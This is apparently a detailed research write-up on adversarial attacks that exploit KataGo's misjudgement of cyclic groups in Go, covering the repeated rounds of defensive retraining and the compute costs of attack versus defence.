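2. The adversary plays on C and captures both stones. Its own stone on C has one liberty left, at B.
3. KataGo would like to play on B and capture that stone. This would leave a KataGo stone on B with A and C empty, which is exactly the arrangement from before step 1.

The games use positional superko, which forbids repeating a board position even if the other player would now be to move, so KataGo cannot recapture. The adversary gets another move in the area and uses the space to complete a second eye for a group that should have been dead.

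Go players call this pattern "sending two, returning one". The gift would be pointless even without superko, since the recapture would only restore the old position with the adversary to move. Simple ignorance of the rule does not explain the blunder, because KataGo had trained under superko rules and its network receives an input marking the moves they forbid.

The adversary has to prepare for a long time before the gift can be decisive. In one game on the team's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. The adversary invaded KataGo's territory several times with stones that correct play would have captured. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when losing them did no harm, and repeated the offer several times over the following moves. At move 263 the adversary made one eye at the top of the board, so a gift there would now save the whole group. KataGo made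 that gift at move 344. It still appeared to be ahead, but it made another decisive gift on the left side at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

Pelrine also reproduced the gift attack, but only when KataGo played at 1 visit. In several attempts at 256 and 512 visits, he set up the right shapes and a stable position on the rest of the board, but KataGo did not offer the gift. The team suspects that the attack depends on a fine balance between the values of moves all over the board, which the trained adversary can maintain but a human cannot easily learn.

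After the team told Wu about the gift attack, he examined older networks and found that they also misjudged its positions. This suggests that the cyclic training did not create the weakness, whereas the hard-coded passing rule had created the seki weakness. The gift adversary did much worse against other 18-block networks, but Wu thinks this is more likely because it had specialised in steering the December network into the trap than because the weakness was new. If he is right, the weakness already existed, and a year of training on rings did not remove it.

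### The February 2024 additions and the May 2024 network

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new adversaries to the seeded collection. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to 0%, measured over 200 games.

The timing is good evidence that the new positions caused the decline. The continuous adversary had beaten every 18-block network until its positions entered the training data, and then its win rate fell sharply. The decline was also faster than the one after the first seeded positions, perhaps because the network could build on what it had already learned about rings, although Tseng and colleagues do not test this explanation.

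They next attacked the May 2024 network. They started with the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, rather than either of the defeated adversaries, and trained it further, repeatedly doubling the victim's visits from 16 to 1,024. The new adversary won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues named it the *big adversary* because its ring is larger and more oblong than the original.

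The team's website describes a game in which KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. The adversary laid out a wide, open shape in its first 23 moves and had filled in the inside group by move 63. For more than 50 moves, it then alternated between playing near the future ring and playing on the right side of the board. From about move 129, it surrounded KataGo's stones in earnest and connected its own, which gave the surrounding groups more liberties and put the capture more moves away. KataGo closed the ring on move 198, which in this game was also the losing mistake, and the adversary captured the ring on move 233.

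The big adversary also beat older 18-block networks, including the one from December 2023. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of its games against the December network, compared with the continuous adversary's 27%. The large-ring weakness therefore already existed in December, but the earlier attack had not found it. The February additions removed two ways of exploiting KataGo and left at least this one in place.

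Pelrine found this attack easier than the previous one. He tried it against the December network, to compare it with his earlier games, and won at 4,096 visits after only two failures. He gave his surrounding groups many liberties and let KataGo's ring form an eye, because both had helped in earlier attacks.

### Did the attacks become narrower?

The main results, in order, are these:

| KataGo network | Adversary | Adversary's win rate | KataGo's visits |
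|---|---|---:|---:|
| June 2022, before seeding | Original cyclic | 97.3% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 0% | 1,600 |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% | 512 |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 3% | 4,096 |
| May 2024 | Gift | 0% | 512 |
| May 2024 | Big | 75% | 4,096 |

Each repaired network lost often to an adversary trained after the repair. At 4,096 visits, the retrained attacks won 47%, then 65%, then 75% of games. This rise does not show that KataGo was becoming easier to exploit, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and different curricula, and at least two of the runs ended before the win rate had levelled off.

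None of these adversaries matched the original's 97.3%, and Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that seeded training makes attacks harder and may reduce their variety. Their best example is the continuous adversary, which built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original attack worked with various shapes. If KataGo now handled most rings correctly, an adversary would have to use the few shapes that still worked. The first fine-tuned adversary also fits this explanation, since it became stronger against the May 2023 network but much weaker against the older one.

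The big adversary makes this reading less convincing. It needed 293 GPU-days of additional training, compared with 1,098 for the continuous adversary, even though its victim had trained on more cyclic positions. It also worked against a range of networks and was easier for a human to copy. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary happened to find a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve in small steps, and that its long curriculum slowed it further. In that case, the attack's uniform shape reflects one training run more than a lack of remaining weaknesses in KataGo.

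Three of the adversaries are related, so the fact that they all play cyclic attacks is only weak evidence that other kinds of attack have disappeared. The continuous and big adversaries both started from the adversary that beat the May 2023 network, which came from the original adversary. The gift adversary, which started from an earlier point in the original adversary's training run, found a different kind of attack.

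There is also no unseeded version of KataGo from 2023 or 2024 to compare with, because all the networks in the official run since December 2022 have trained on games that include the seeded positions. Over the same period, KataGo's general strength increased and its network design changed, and either could have made attacks harder. The sharp drops after February 2024 are therefore better evidence for what seeding does than the general difficulty of attacking later networks. They show that seeding reliably defeats a known attack, but not how many unknown attacks it also removes.

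### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network was the last and strongest of its size when Tseng and colleagues chose it. That same month, KataGo began releasing larger networks with 28 blocks, which soon surpassed it. The team did not attack these because its modified version of KataGo could not run them without further engineering work.

According to its release notes, KataGo version 1.16.0, released in 2025, introduced a new way of generating training data. In the notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026, the developers wrote that the networks were still improving and asked volunteers to donate computing time. By August 2026, KaTrain, a program for practising and reviewing games with KataGo, included KataGo version 1.18.1. However, a new software release is not evidence about the cyclic weakness. The seeded positions affect the networks through the training data, and their effect can only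 be measured by attacking the resulting networks.

No adversary newly trained against the networks of 2025 or 2026 is publicly known, nor is any statement from Wu about how well they would withstand one. Wu made modest claims for the earlier networks, writing in the title of a 2023 post that KataGo "should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now" (cited by Tseng and colleagues). The latest measured result is the big adversary's 75% win rate against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. Two more years of training could have made the current networks much more robust, but in 2023 and 2024 each network that had learned to beat the known attacks lost to a retrained adversary.

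Two widely reported events of 2026 could be mistaken for new evidence. In August, the Chinese professional Ke Jie, winner of eight world titles, told livestream viewers that he now knew how to beat AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had once defeated him. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), published by an independent account on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, Ke said the way to win is to play like an idiot. He said researchers had used a very weak AI to beat a strong one, and that humans could copy the weak AI's chaotic moves and win even after giving the strong one nine stones.

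This closely resembles the attack that Wang's team published and Pelrine's nine-stone game from that research. The report mentions no game in which Ke used the method, and it doesn't name the network or give a visit count. Ke is well qualified to judge Go positions, but did not test the claim that the exploit still works.

Shin Jin-seo's July match against KataGo was a real contest of a different kind. Shin, the world's top-ranked player, won the televised series in Seoul 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap, which Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts at roughly 18 points. He lost the first game but won the second by 4.5 points, following a standard opening sequence for more than 50 moves without an error and later cutting a large white group in the centre in two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes the third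 game, which he won by 11.5 points, as calm territorial play. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

Neither newspaper mentions a ring, a gift or deliberately bad moves. Shin had spent months studying KataGo, and he thought its weakness was that it avoids desperate risks even when it is behind. He used this when the handicap had already put him ahead. He also said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

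## Repeated rounds of attack and defence

Each repair to KataGo's official training run came after an outsider discovered an attack. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a developer could do both the attacking and the repairing in advance. They trained a victim to beat the current adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the repaired victim, and went through this cycle nine times. The final victim beat all the adversaries used in its training, but the last adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits.

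*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post, describes two possible explanations for the cyclic weakness. KataGo might judge groups almost correctly, apart from one or two bugs that some adversarial training could remove. Or it might have "a huge field of miscalibrations", so that an attacker can always train a new adversary with a new exploit. One repair followed by one successful attack is consistent with both explanations. A long series of repairs and attacks is better evidence for telling them apart, because if only a few bugs remained, new attacks should become harder to find and eventually stop appearing.

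### The procedure

The first victim, $v_0$, is the June 2022 KataGo network, from before any seeded training. The first adversary, $a_0$, is the original cyclic adversary that Wang and colleagues trained to beat it. Each round $n$, from 1 to 9, then has two halves:

1. **Defence.** Start $v_n$ from the weights and past training data of $v_{n-1}$. Train it on a mixture of 82% self-play games and 18% games against a frozen copy of $a_{n-1}$. Stop when its win rate against $a_{n-1}$ levels off.
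2. **Attack.** Start $a_n$ from $a_{n-1}$ and train it by victim-play against a frozen copy of $v_n$, raising the victim's visits as the adversary improves. Stop when the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it has used up its computing budget.

The team chose each $v_n$ by hand from the versions saved during its training. They looked for a high win rate against the adversary, preferably where neighbouring versions also did well. They always used the latest version of the adversary, because its win rate rose fairly steadily.

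In the defence games, the victim used 300 visits per move and the adversary 600. About half of the adversary's visits run the victim's larger network, so both sides used a similar amount of compute.

Training on games against the adversary is less efficient than training on Wu's seeded positions, but it doesn't require a Go expert to prepare positions. Tseng and colleagues also devoted 18% of training games to the attack, compared with Wu's initial 0.08%, because they were more willing to give up some strength in ordinary games.

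### Choosing the mixture

Gleave and colleagues' robot runner lost the ability to play a normal opponent after training only against an adversary, so some self-play was necessary. To find out how much, Tseng and colleagues ran a preliminary test on recorded games. They downloaded recent self-play data from KataGo's public archive. The adversarial data came from two trial runs in which the June 2022 network played only against the original cyclic adversary.

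The team then trained the June 2022 network for 25 million steps on each of ten data mixtures, in which self-play made up between 25% and 99% of the data. They measured general strength by the win rate against a frozen copy of the original network, and progress in fixing the weakness by the win rate against the adversary. General strength often fell sharply when self-play was 80% of the data or less, and the win rate against the adversary rose more slowly when it was 95% or more, so the team chose 90%.

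That figure refers to training data. Because self-play games yield about twice as many policy examples, 82% of games gives the right share:

$$\frac{2\times 0.82}{2\times 0.82+0.18}\approx 0.90$$

The test measured how quickly a network learned to beat one fixed adversary. It included no retrained attacks, so a different mixture might make new attacks harder to find.

Tseng and colleagues also had to lower the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each change to the network's weights. At KataGo's default rate, the network lost a lot of strength at the start of the repair. They used a tenth of the default, which was closer to the rate at which the June 2022 network had last trained. A fifth of the default gave worse progress, and a twentieth was not noticeably better than a tenth.

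### Why the victims did not forget

KataGo trains on samples from a window of its most recent data. If $N$ is the total number of rows of data so far and $m_0$ is the starting window of 250,000 rows, the window's size is

$$m=\frac{0.4\,m_0^{0.35}}{0.65}\left(N^{0.65}-m_0^{0.65}\right)+m_0$$

The June 2022 network had trained on 2.9 billion rows, which gives a window of about 68 million rows. KataGo performs about a million training steps for every 250,000 rows, so the 256 million steps of all nine defence rounds correspond to about 64 million rows. Games from the first round were therefore still in the window in the ninth round.

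Each victim played only the latest adversary but kept training on recorded games against all the earlier ones. With at least 16 visits, every victim kept its defence against every adversary from earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues think the recorded games probably helped, though they had not planned for the victims to keep training on them.

Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Reaching 100% was much harder, even though these adversaries played a weak strategy and never changed during the defence. In round 1, the win rate levelled off less than a quarter of the way through the run. The team kept training in the hope of a consistent 100%, but the victims rarely reached it in any round.

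The adversaries could also still beat earlier victims, even though their smaller training window and longer runs meant that each round pushed out all the data from the one before. This suggests that an attack developed against a later victim also works on its predecessors.

This does not always happen when two sides train in turn. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), adversaries learn to disrupt a wind farm's controller with false sensor readings. Adversaries trained with two of the methods forgot what they had learned, and later versions were less effective against a fixed expert controller than the first version.

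In Go, later victims and later adversaries each beat the earlier versions of their opponents, so the series did not go in circles as the rock-paper-scissors victim did. The victims accumulated defences, but each new defence was too narrow to prevent another successful attack.

The repair somewhat reduced the victim's general strength. At 4,096 visits each, the final victim lost 66% of its games to the June 2022 network it had started from. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 5,017 Elo, about 107 points below that network but far above the highest historical human rating of 3,877. (A 100-point Elo lead means winning about 64% of games.) The adversarial games may not be the only cause of the decline, because the team had also simplified KataGo's self-play by removing handicap games and using only one set of rules.

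### How the attack training changed

In the first four rounds, each adversary began its curriculum against partly trained versions of the new victim. In round 1, for example, it played versions saved 4 million and then 16 million steps into the defence, followed by the finished $v_1$. The team raised the finished victim's visits from 32 to 1,024, doubling them whenever the adversary's win rate passed 75%.

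This approach stopped working in round 4. When the curriculum moved from a partly trained victim at 128 visits to the finished $v_4$ at 64 visits, the adversary won only 3% of games and was not improving. The team went back and trained it for longer against the partly trained victim. They also turned on a more cautious way of choosing moves that KataGo normally uses outside training, which probably made the victim stronger. On its second attempt against $v_4$ at 64 visits, the adversary won 5% of games.

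Starting against the finished $v_4$ at only 4 visits worked better than starting against partly trained victims. Every finished victim was easy to beat when it used almost no search, so the adversary could win some games immediately and learn from them. From round 5 on, Tseng and colleagues started with the finished victim at very few visits instead. They suspect that doing this from the beginning of round 4 would have saved 420 GPU-days.

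Progress remained slow. In round 5, the team stopped when the victim was at only 32 visits, because they did not expect to get much further within their budget. After that, they aimed for about 250 million training steps per attack instead of a particular level of play. They did another long run only in round 9, as the final test.

### The same attack in different shapes

All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks. To compare the attacks, Tseng and colleagues looked at the board when each adversary captured the ring in games it had won. They rotated and reflected the boards to put the rings in the same region, then counted how often each point belonged to the ring or to the stones inside it. The table combines these counts with the researchers' reading of individual games.

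| Round | Most visits the victim used in attack training | Main features of the attack |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | Small living group inside; the ring has an eye |
| 2 | 1,024 | Very large group inside, larger ring |
| 3 | 256 | Smaller ring, closer to the centre in one direction |
| 4 | 256 | Small inside group; ring closer to the centre in the other direction |
| 5 | 32 | Small inside group, larger ring |
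| 6 | 16 | Little change from round 5 |
| 7 | 64 | Inside group contains kos, usually two or three |
| 8 | 16 | Usually one ko; inside shape varies more |
| 9 | 512 | Four stones in a diamond, slightly smaller ring |

The order of play also changed in rounds 4 to 6. In most of the attacks, the adversary builds the inside group early and lets the victim take territory around it. In these rounds, the adversary first outlined its own territory, with the future inside group at the edge. The victim then invaded and cut that group off, forming the ring in the process.

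A human player would barely notice the difference between these attacks. The defence is still to capture the inside group in time, so someone who can beat one attack can almost certainly beat them all. The victims had to learn each version separately. If they had learned the general rule from the first few rings, the adversary should not have benefited from changing the inside group from a large block to a small diamond.

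### The final adversary

The final adversary, $a_9$, trained against $v_9$ at no more than 512 visits, but its attack also worked against much deeper search. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

*Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, describes one of the games at 65,536 visits. On move 39, the adversary completed its diamond of four stones near the centre. It then played around that area and let the victim form a ring around the diamond, which the victim closed by move 80. The adversary let the ring grow and gradually surrounded it, completing the encirclement on move 193. The ring was already lost by then, although the adversary did not capture it until move 231.

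$a_9$ also worked outside the series, against KataGo's December 2023 network, which has a different design. Without any training against that network, it won 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The continuous adversary, which was trained to attack the December network, won only 5% of games against $v_9$. The two repairs, one using hand-picked positions and the other using automated opponents, therefore left at least one weakness in common.

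The continuous adversary also gives a rough test of whether each round helped against an attack from outside the series. The victims improved against it up to $v_4$, but not after that. So training on a few kinds of ring gave some protection against another kind, but the later rounds added no measurable protection on this test. This could be a limit of the method, or the later victims may have had less to learn from, because the adversaries had trouble in several rounds after the fourth.

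### Two attacks that started outside the series

The adversary $a_9$ had benefited from all eight victims that came before $v_9$, but a real attacker would probably have access only to the finished program. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against $v_9$ without using any of the intermediate victims.

The *atari adversary* started from the same early, non-cyclic version of the original adversary as the gift attack. The team first trained it against $v_9$ at 1 visit, then doubled $v_9$'s visits until they reached 512. It won 81% of games against $v_9$ at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096.

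In Go, a group is in *atari* when it has only one liberty left, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. This adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari. It also draws the victim into making *bamboo joints*, which are two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection because if the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the owner can play on the other and keep the pairs together.

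In the game on the team's website, the victim makes its first bamboo joint on move 24 and two more on moves 28 and 52. By move 102, its stones form a large ring, which the adversary spends more than 100 moves surrounding. On move 217, the adversary threatens to cut through one of the joints. The victim connects on moves 218 and 220, and each connection uses one of the ring's liberties. Another mistake on move 222 leaves the ring open to capture, and the adversary takes it on move 223. The victim should have captured one of the adversary's stones in atari, which would have given the ring more liberties.

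The *stalling adversary* started from the finished original adversary. Its training began against $v_9$ at 8 visits, and the visit count increased to 512. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

The attack begins with several passes. When the attacker plays Black, the victim could win at once by passing in reply, because White gets 7.5 extra points, but a default KataGo setting prevents it from doing so. Without that setting, the attack no longer works when the attacker plays Black, although Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the setting off would have produced another cyclic attack.

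It isn't clear what the adversary gains by passing. The resulting positions have an unusual number of stones for the stage of the game, which may make the victim's network less accurate. Passing may also fit with the adversary's tendency to build long groups on the second line, near the edge. These groups leave the centre, where the ring will form, to the victim. They also create many small but worthwhile moves elsewhere, which can divert the victim's search.

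In one game, the adversary makes its first real move on move 9, completes a fairly ordinary inside group on move 63, and starts surrounding the victim in earnest on move 105. Meanwhile, the victim spends many moves on the left side, next to one of the long groups. At move 232, the victim could still save the ring by attacking Black's group in the lower right corner, but it plays at the top instead. The adversary then fills another liberty, after which the victim can no longer save the ring, and captures it on move 341.

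Both attacks were effective at 512 visits, well above the superhuman threshold of 64, so an attacker who has never seen $v_9$'s predecessors can exploit it. They don't show that such an attacker could beat it at 4,096 visits, which only $a_9$ did, with eight rounds of preparation. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the research, reports that the protection each victim learned did not transfer to adversaries it had not trained against. However, the low win rates at 4,096 visits show that $v_9$ was harder to attack at that level than the undefended KataGo had been.

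### How much depends on where an attack starts

Tseng and colleagues had expected the stalling adversary to be the stronger of the two, because it started from an attack that already worked against KataGo with deep search. It did no better than the atari adversary at 4,096 visits, and its training also levelled off. Across all the attacks on repaired networks, the starting point explains some of the results but not all of them:

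| Adversary | Starting point | Victims in its training | Result at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Final iterated ($a_9$) | Previous adversary in the series | Nine successive victims | 59% |
| Continuous | Adversary that beat the May 2023 network | Successive KataGo networks | 65% |
| Big | Adversary that beat the May 2023 network | One network | 75% |
| Stalling | Finished original adversary | One network | 5% |
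| Atari | Early, non-cyclic version | One network | 4% |
| Gift | Early, non-cyclic version | One network | Falls sharply above 1,024 visits |

Both attacks that began with the early version failed against deep search. The two adversaries that trained against a gradual succession of victims succeeded. But the big and stalling adversaries both started from developed cyclic attacks and trained against one network, and only the big adversary succeeded. The total amount of training may also matter, because the three successful adversaries used the most computing, counting their earlier training.

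The games also show that an adversary's starting point influences the attack it develops. The atari adversary still surrounds its victim with single stones that the victim could capture, but now adds a ring. It stopped improving even though the attack $a_9$ found was available against the same victim.

In another trial, the team started the adversary from a much stronger network, the June 2022 KataGo network, and trained it to beat a frozen copy. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million steps, by which point other adversaries had made clear progress. More training might have helped, since the original cyclic adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against deep search.

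A levelled-off training curve is therefore weak evidence that the victim is robust. The atari adversary's curve could have levelled off because the adversary had reached its limit, or because it had not yet found a better version of the attack.

### Were some of the victims robust?

The same uncertainty affects three of the nine rounds. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 won few games against their own victims once those victims used 16 visits or more. Taken alone, this could mean that the defence worked as intended and that $v_5$, $v_6$ and $v_8$ were harder to exploit than the victims before and after them.

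Tseng and colleagues think it more likely that the adversaries got stuck during training, refining an attack that worked somewhat when a different one would have worked much better. Their main evidence is that $a_9$ beats every victim in the series, including these three, even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier training runs had missed attacks that work on those victims. The atari adversary is a known example of this problem, since it got stuck with an inferior attack on $v_9$.

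Short training runs may explain two of the failures. The team stopped the attacks in rounds 6 and 8 after about 230 million steps each. They had planned to stop round 7 at 200 million, but the adversary began to improve noticeably faster at 190 million, so they let it continue to 372 million. Longer runs in rounds 6 and 8 might have brought a similar improvement.

Round 5 is harder to explain this way. Its adversary trained for 535 million steps, nearly as many as the 622 million in round 9, but only reached a victim with 32 visits, compared with 512 in round 9. $v_5$ may have been harder to attack, but the two rounds are not fully comparable because the team changed several settings for both players during round 9, partly to make the victim play in training as it did in evaluation.

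The success of $a_9$ against $v_5$ does not answer the question either. It shows that a winning attack existed, but the adversary had gone through four more rounds by then, so it does not show how much training would have been needed to find the attack when $v_5$ was first attacked. Tseng and colleagues accept that $v_5$, $v_6$ and $v_8$ may have had higher training-compute robustness, but consider it equally plausible that the adversaries were stuck. A fairer test would be to train several adversaries from different starting points against $v_5$ and $v_9$, with the same budget and settings.

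If the adversaries were stuck, the defence also received less useful training than one would expect from nine rounds. The victims $v_6$, $v_7$ and $v_9$ trained against the three weak adversaries. Throughout its training run, $v_9$ won about 97% of its games against $a_8$, so it had little left to learn from that opponent at normal search settings. Tseng and colleagues doubt that the victim learns much from defending against such weak adversaries.

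The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that stronger and more varied attacks would produce a more robust victim. Attack training already took most of the computing, and each adversary inherited its predecessor's behaviour. Training against a population of different opponents might avoid that inheritance. But the slow rounds are not good evidence that cyclic attacks were running out, since the longest attack run after round 4 found one that beat every victim in the series.

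## How much training the defence takes

Training KataGo to beat a known attack takes little compute. In Tseng and colleagues' nine-round experiment, this training took between 8 and 85 GPU-days per round, while training the next attack took between 238 and 1,195. Nobody has measured how much compute it would take to make KataGo resist every variant of the cyclic attack. That depends mainly on how many variants exist and how many of them KataGo learns to resist in each round, and neither number is known.

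### Learning to beat a known attack

In the table, "defence" is the victim's training against the previous adversary, and "attack" is the next adversary's training against the retrained victim. Steps are in millions.

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Attack cost as a multiple of defence | Defence, steps | Attack, steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 4 | 61 | 150 |
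| 2 | 16 | 439 | 27 | 22 | 253 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 27 | 16 | 213 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 149 | 11 | 983 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 72 | 10 | 535 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 8 | 20 | 228 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 25 | 13 | 372 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 10 | 32 | 230 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 12 | 71 | 622 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | 18 | 256 | 3,587 |

The two defence rounds that used the most compute ran longer than they needed to. In round 1, the victim's win rate levelled off after only 14 GPU-days and 16 million steps. The team let round 9 run longest because it was the last. The extra training barely changed the victim's win rate at 300 visits, but raised it from 49% to 74% at 8 visits, where the victim searches very little. In rounds 6 and 7, the program accidentally generated games faster than the network trained on them, so those rounds used more compute per step.

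Rounds 2 to 5 each took between 8 and 16 GPU-days, compared with 14 for round 1. Training against earlier adversaries did not greatly reduce the compute needed to beat the next one.

These costs are tiny compared with KataGo's original training. KataGo stores its training data in *rows*, each of which holds one position and the outputs the network should learn for it. At 250,000 rows per million steps, the 16 million steps in round 1 correspond to

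$$16\times 250{,}000 = 4\text{ million rows}$$

The June 2022 network had already trained on 2.9 billion rows, so learning to beat the original cyclic adversary added about 0.14% to that total. All nine rounds added about 64 million rows, or 2.2%. They also added 282 GPU-days to an estimated 21,681, or 1.3%.

About a tenth of the new rows came from games against the adversary. By the time the win rate levelled off in round 1, these totalled roughly 400,000 rows, or about 0.6% of the network's training window of 68 million.

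KataGo's official run took much longer to learn the same defence from seeded positions. The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million steps, mostly because so few games started from those positions. If it took 300 million steps, or 75 million rows, then seeded games supplied about 60,000 rows at a 0.08% share, or about 225,000 at 0.3%. These figures are rough because the share changed over time and games that start in the middle yield fewer rows. But they suggest that the official run needed no more examples of the exploit than the nine-round experiment did, and that those examples were spread over far more ordinary training.

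We can estimate the compute used for the seeded games in the same way. KataGo's run used about 2,800 GPU-days between the last unseeded network in December 2022 and the May 2023 network. A share of 0.08% would be about 2 GPU-days, and a share of 0.3% about 8. By December 2023, the run had used about 10,400 GPU-days since the seeding began, so the same shares give between 8 and 31 GPU-days for the seeded games. These figures leave out the hours Wu spent choosing positions, and they assume that a seeded game takes as much compute as a full one. Even if they are several times too low, resisting a known attack took little compute.

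### Finding the next attack

Over the nine rounds, attack training used 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as defence training. Tseng and colleagues call this the bottleneck of the method. The defending network sees a working exploit from its first game, while the attacking network has to discover one by trial and error, in games that take more compute as the victim searches more.

The exact ratio of attack compute to defence compute depends on what is counted. The first attack used 703 GPU-days because the team ran too few games in parallel, and the 238 in the table is their estimate of what it would have taken with better settings. Using the actual figure raises the ratio to about 20. Removing the 420 GPU-days that the team thinks they wasted in round 4 lowers it to about 17. No victim trained against the ninth adversary, so a developer who wanted only the final victim could have skipped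 that attack, lowering the ratio to about 15. The team also converted most of its compute figures from newer graphics processors using estimated speeds. On any of these counts, finding attacks took more than ten times as much compute as learning to beat them.

The next table shows how much adversary training it took to break each network at 4,096 visits. "Added" counts only the training done after the previous adversary in the same line, and "total" also counts the training the adversary inherited.

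| Network attacked | Added GPU-days | Added steps (millions) | Total GPU-days | Total as share of victim's cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2022, undefended | 2,223 | 545 | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 168 | 3,378 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 630 | 4,476 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 293 | 213 | 3,671 | 9% |
| Final nine-round victim, $v_9$ | 1,005 | 622 | 7,337 | 26% |

The additional compute for the three official KataGo networks fell from 1,155 GPU-days to 293, but this isn't a clear trend because the runs had different starting points and stopped at different win rates. Each network also had only one main cyclic attack, so we don't know how much the compute would vary if someone repeated the same run.

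The number of GPU-days also depends heavily on how much the victim searches during training. The attack on the May 2023 network took about 6.9 GPU-days per million steps, partly because its victim used up to 2,048 visits. The attack on the December network mostly used 512 visits or fewer and took about 1.7 GPU-days per million steps. Of the three attacks, the one on the May 2023 network took the fewest steps but the most GPU-days.

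Another problem with the December attack was that the script that controlled when to make the victim stronger overestimated the adversary's win rate, because it used an unrepresentative sample of games. The team had to lower the victim from 1,024 visits back to 256 and continue from there. Some of the training counted for that attack was therefore due to this error and not to the network's robustness.

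Total training compute is easier to compare, because every total counts from an untrained adversary. Training an adversary to win most games at 4,096 visits took at most 2,223 GPU-days against the undefended network, 3,671 against the May 2024 network and 7,337 against $v_9$. These figures are upper bounds on training-compute robustness, and the 7,337 also depends on the attacker having access to all the intermediate victims.

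The atari adversary can be compared more closely with the original adversary because it did not use the intermediate victims. It reached a win rate above 60% against $v_9$ at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, counting the early training it shared with the original adversary. The original had taken longer to exploit the undefended KataGo, so nine rounds of defence had not increased the training an attack needed at that amount of search. They had increased it at 4,096 visits, where the atari adversary stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days with very few wins, whereas the original had quickly learned to beat victims with deep search.

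After the May 2023 attack, Wang and colleagues wrote that breaking a repaired network took more compute per unit of win rate than breaking an undefended one. They thought much more adversarial training could plausibly make KataGo require too much compute to exploit. A year later, an adversary used 293 additional GPU-days of training, which is evidence against a steep rise in the compute needed, though it had already inherited 3,378 GPU-days of training.

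### What the percentages count

Wang and colleagues put the original attack at 14% of KataGo's training compute, and Tseng and colleagues put it at 10%, because they estimated KataGo's compute differently. Wang's team estimated just under 16,000 GPU-days. Tseng's team estimated 21,681 GPU-days because they gave less weight to an early period when KataGo trained with smaller networks, and allowed for the deeper search that KataGo later used to generate its games.

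Tseng's team based their estimate on a part of KataGo's training that took 5,451 GPU-days to produce 761 million rows, or about 7.2 GPU-days per million rows. They assumed that each row took 1.25 times as much compute once KataGo moved to a training run shared among volunteers, and 1.75 times as much after another increase in search in March 2023. This formula reproduces their figures for the other KataGo networks, but for the May 2024 network it gives about 38,300 GPU-days, while they list 41,511. Using the lower figure would raise the attack's share from 9% to 10%.

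The final nine-round attack is listed as using 26% as much compute as its victim. The adversary's 7,337 GPU-days include the original attack and all nine rounds of attack training. The victim's 28,296 GPU-days include the original KataGo network, the nine defence rounds, and the original adversary and first eight attacks, which the defence needed. The last attack alone used 3.6% of the victim's total.

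The relevant figure depends on whether the attacker already has the previous adversary. An attacker starting from nothing must also do the inherited training, while one who has that adversary needs only the additional training. For the attack on the May 2024 network, the figures are 9% and 0.7% respectively.

Tseng and colleagues write in their introduction that an adversary can be retrained against KataGo's seeded defence with "just 8% of the compute used for the defense", but they do not give the calculation there. Turning the original adversary into the one that beat the May 2024 network took 1,155 + 293 = 1,448 GPU-days. This is 7.9% of the about 18,400 GPU-days that KataGo's run used between the start of seeding and that network. If this is the intended calculation, "the defense" means all of KataGo's training in those 17 months, nearly all of which was ordinary self-play.

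The seeded games alone, at a share between 0.08% and 0.3%, used roughly 15 to 55 GPU-days over the same period. If only those games count as the defence, retraining the adversary took between 26 and 100 times as much compute as the defence. An attack can therefore take a small fraction of the compute needed to build a strong Go program and still take far more than the defence it defeats.

### Covering a whole class of attacks

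The figures so far cover one attack at a time, but a lasting repair would have to work against cyclic attacks in general. To see what this might cost, suppose that there are $N$ variants of the cyclic attack, and that each round finds one and teaches the victim to beat it without helping against the others. On average, a round of the experiment cost 568 GPU-days for the attack and 31 for the defence, so the total cost would be

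$$C(N)=N\,(568+31)\approx 600N$$

| Number of variants | Defence alone, if all attacks are known | Finding and defending | Compared with the original KataGo network |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 310 | 6,000 | 0.3 times |
| 36 | 1,130 | 21,600 | 1.0 times |
| 100 | 3,100 | 60,000 | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 | 31,000 | 600,000 | 28 times |

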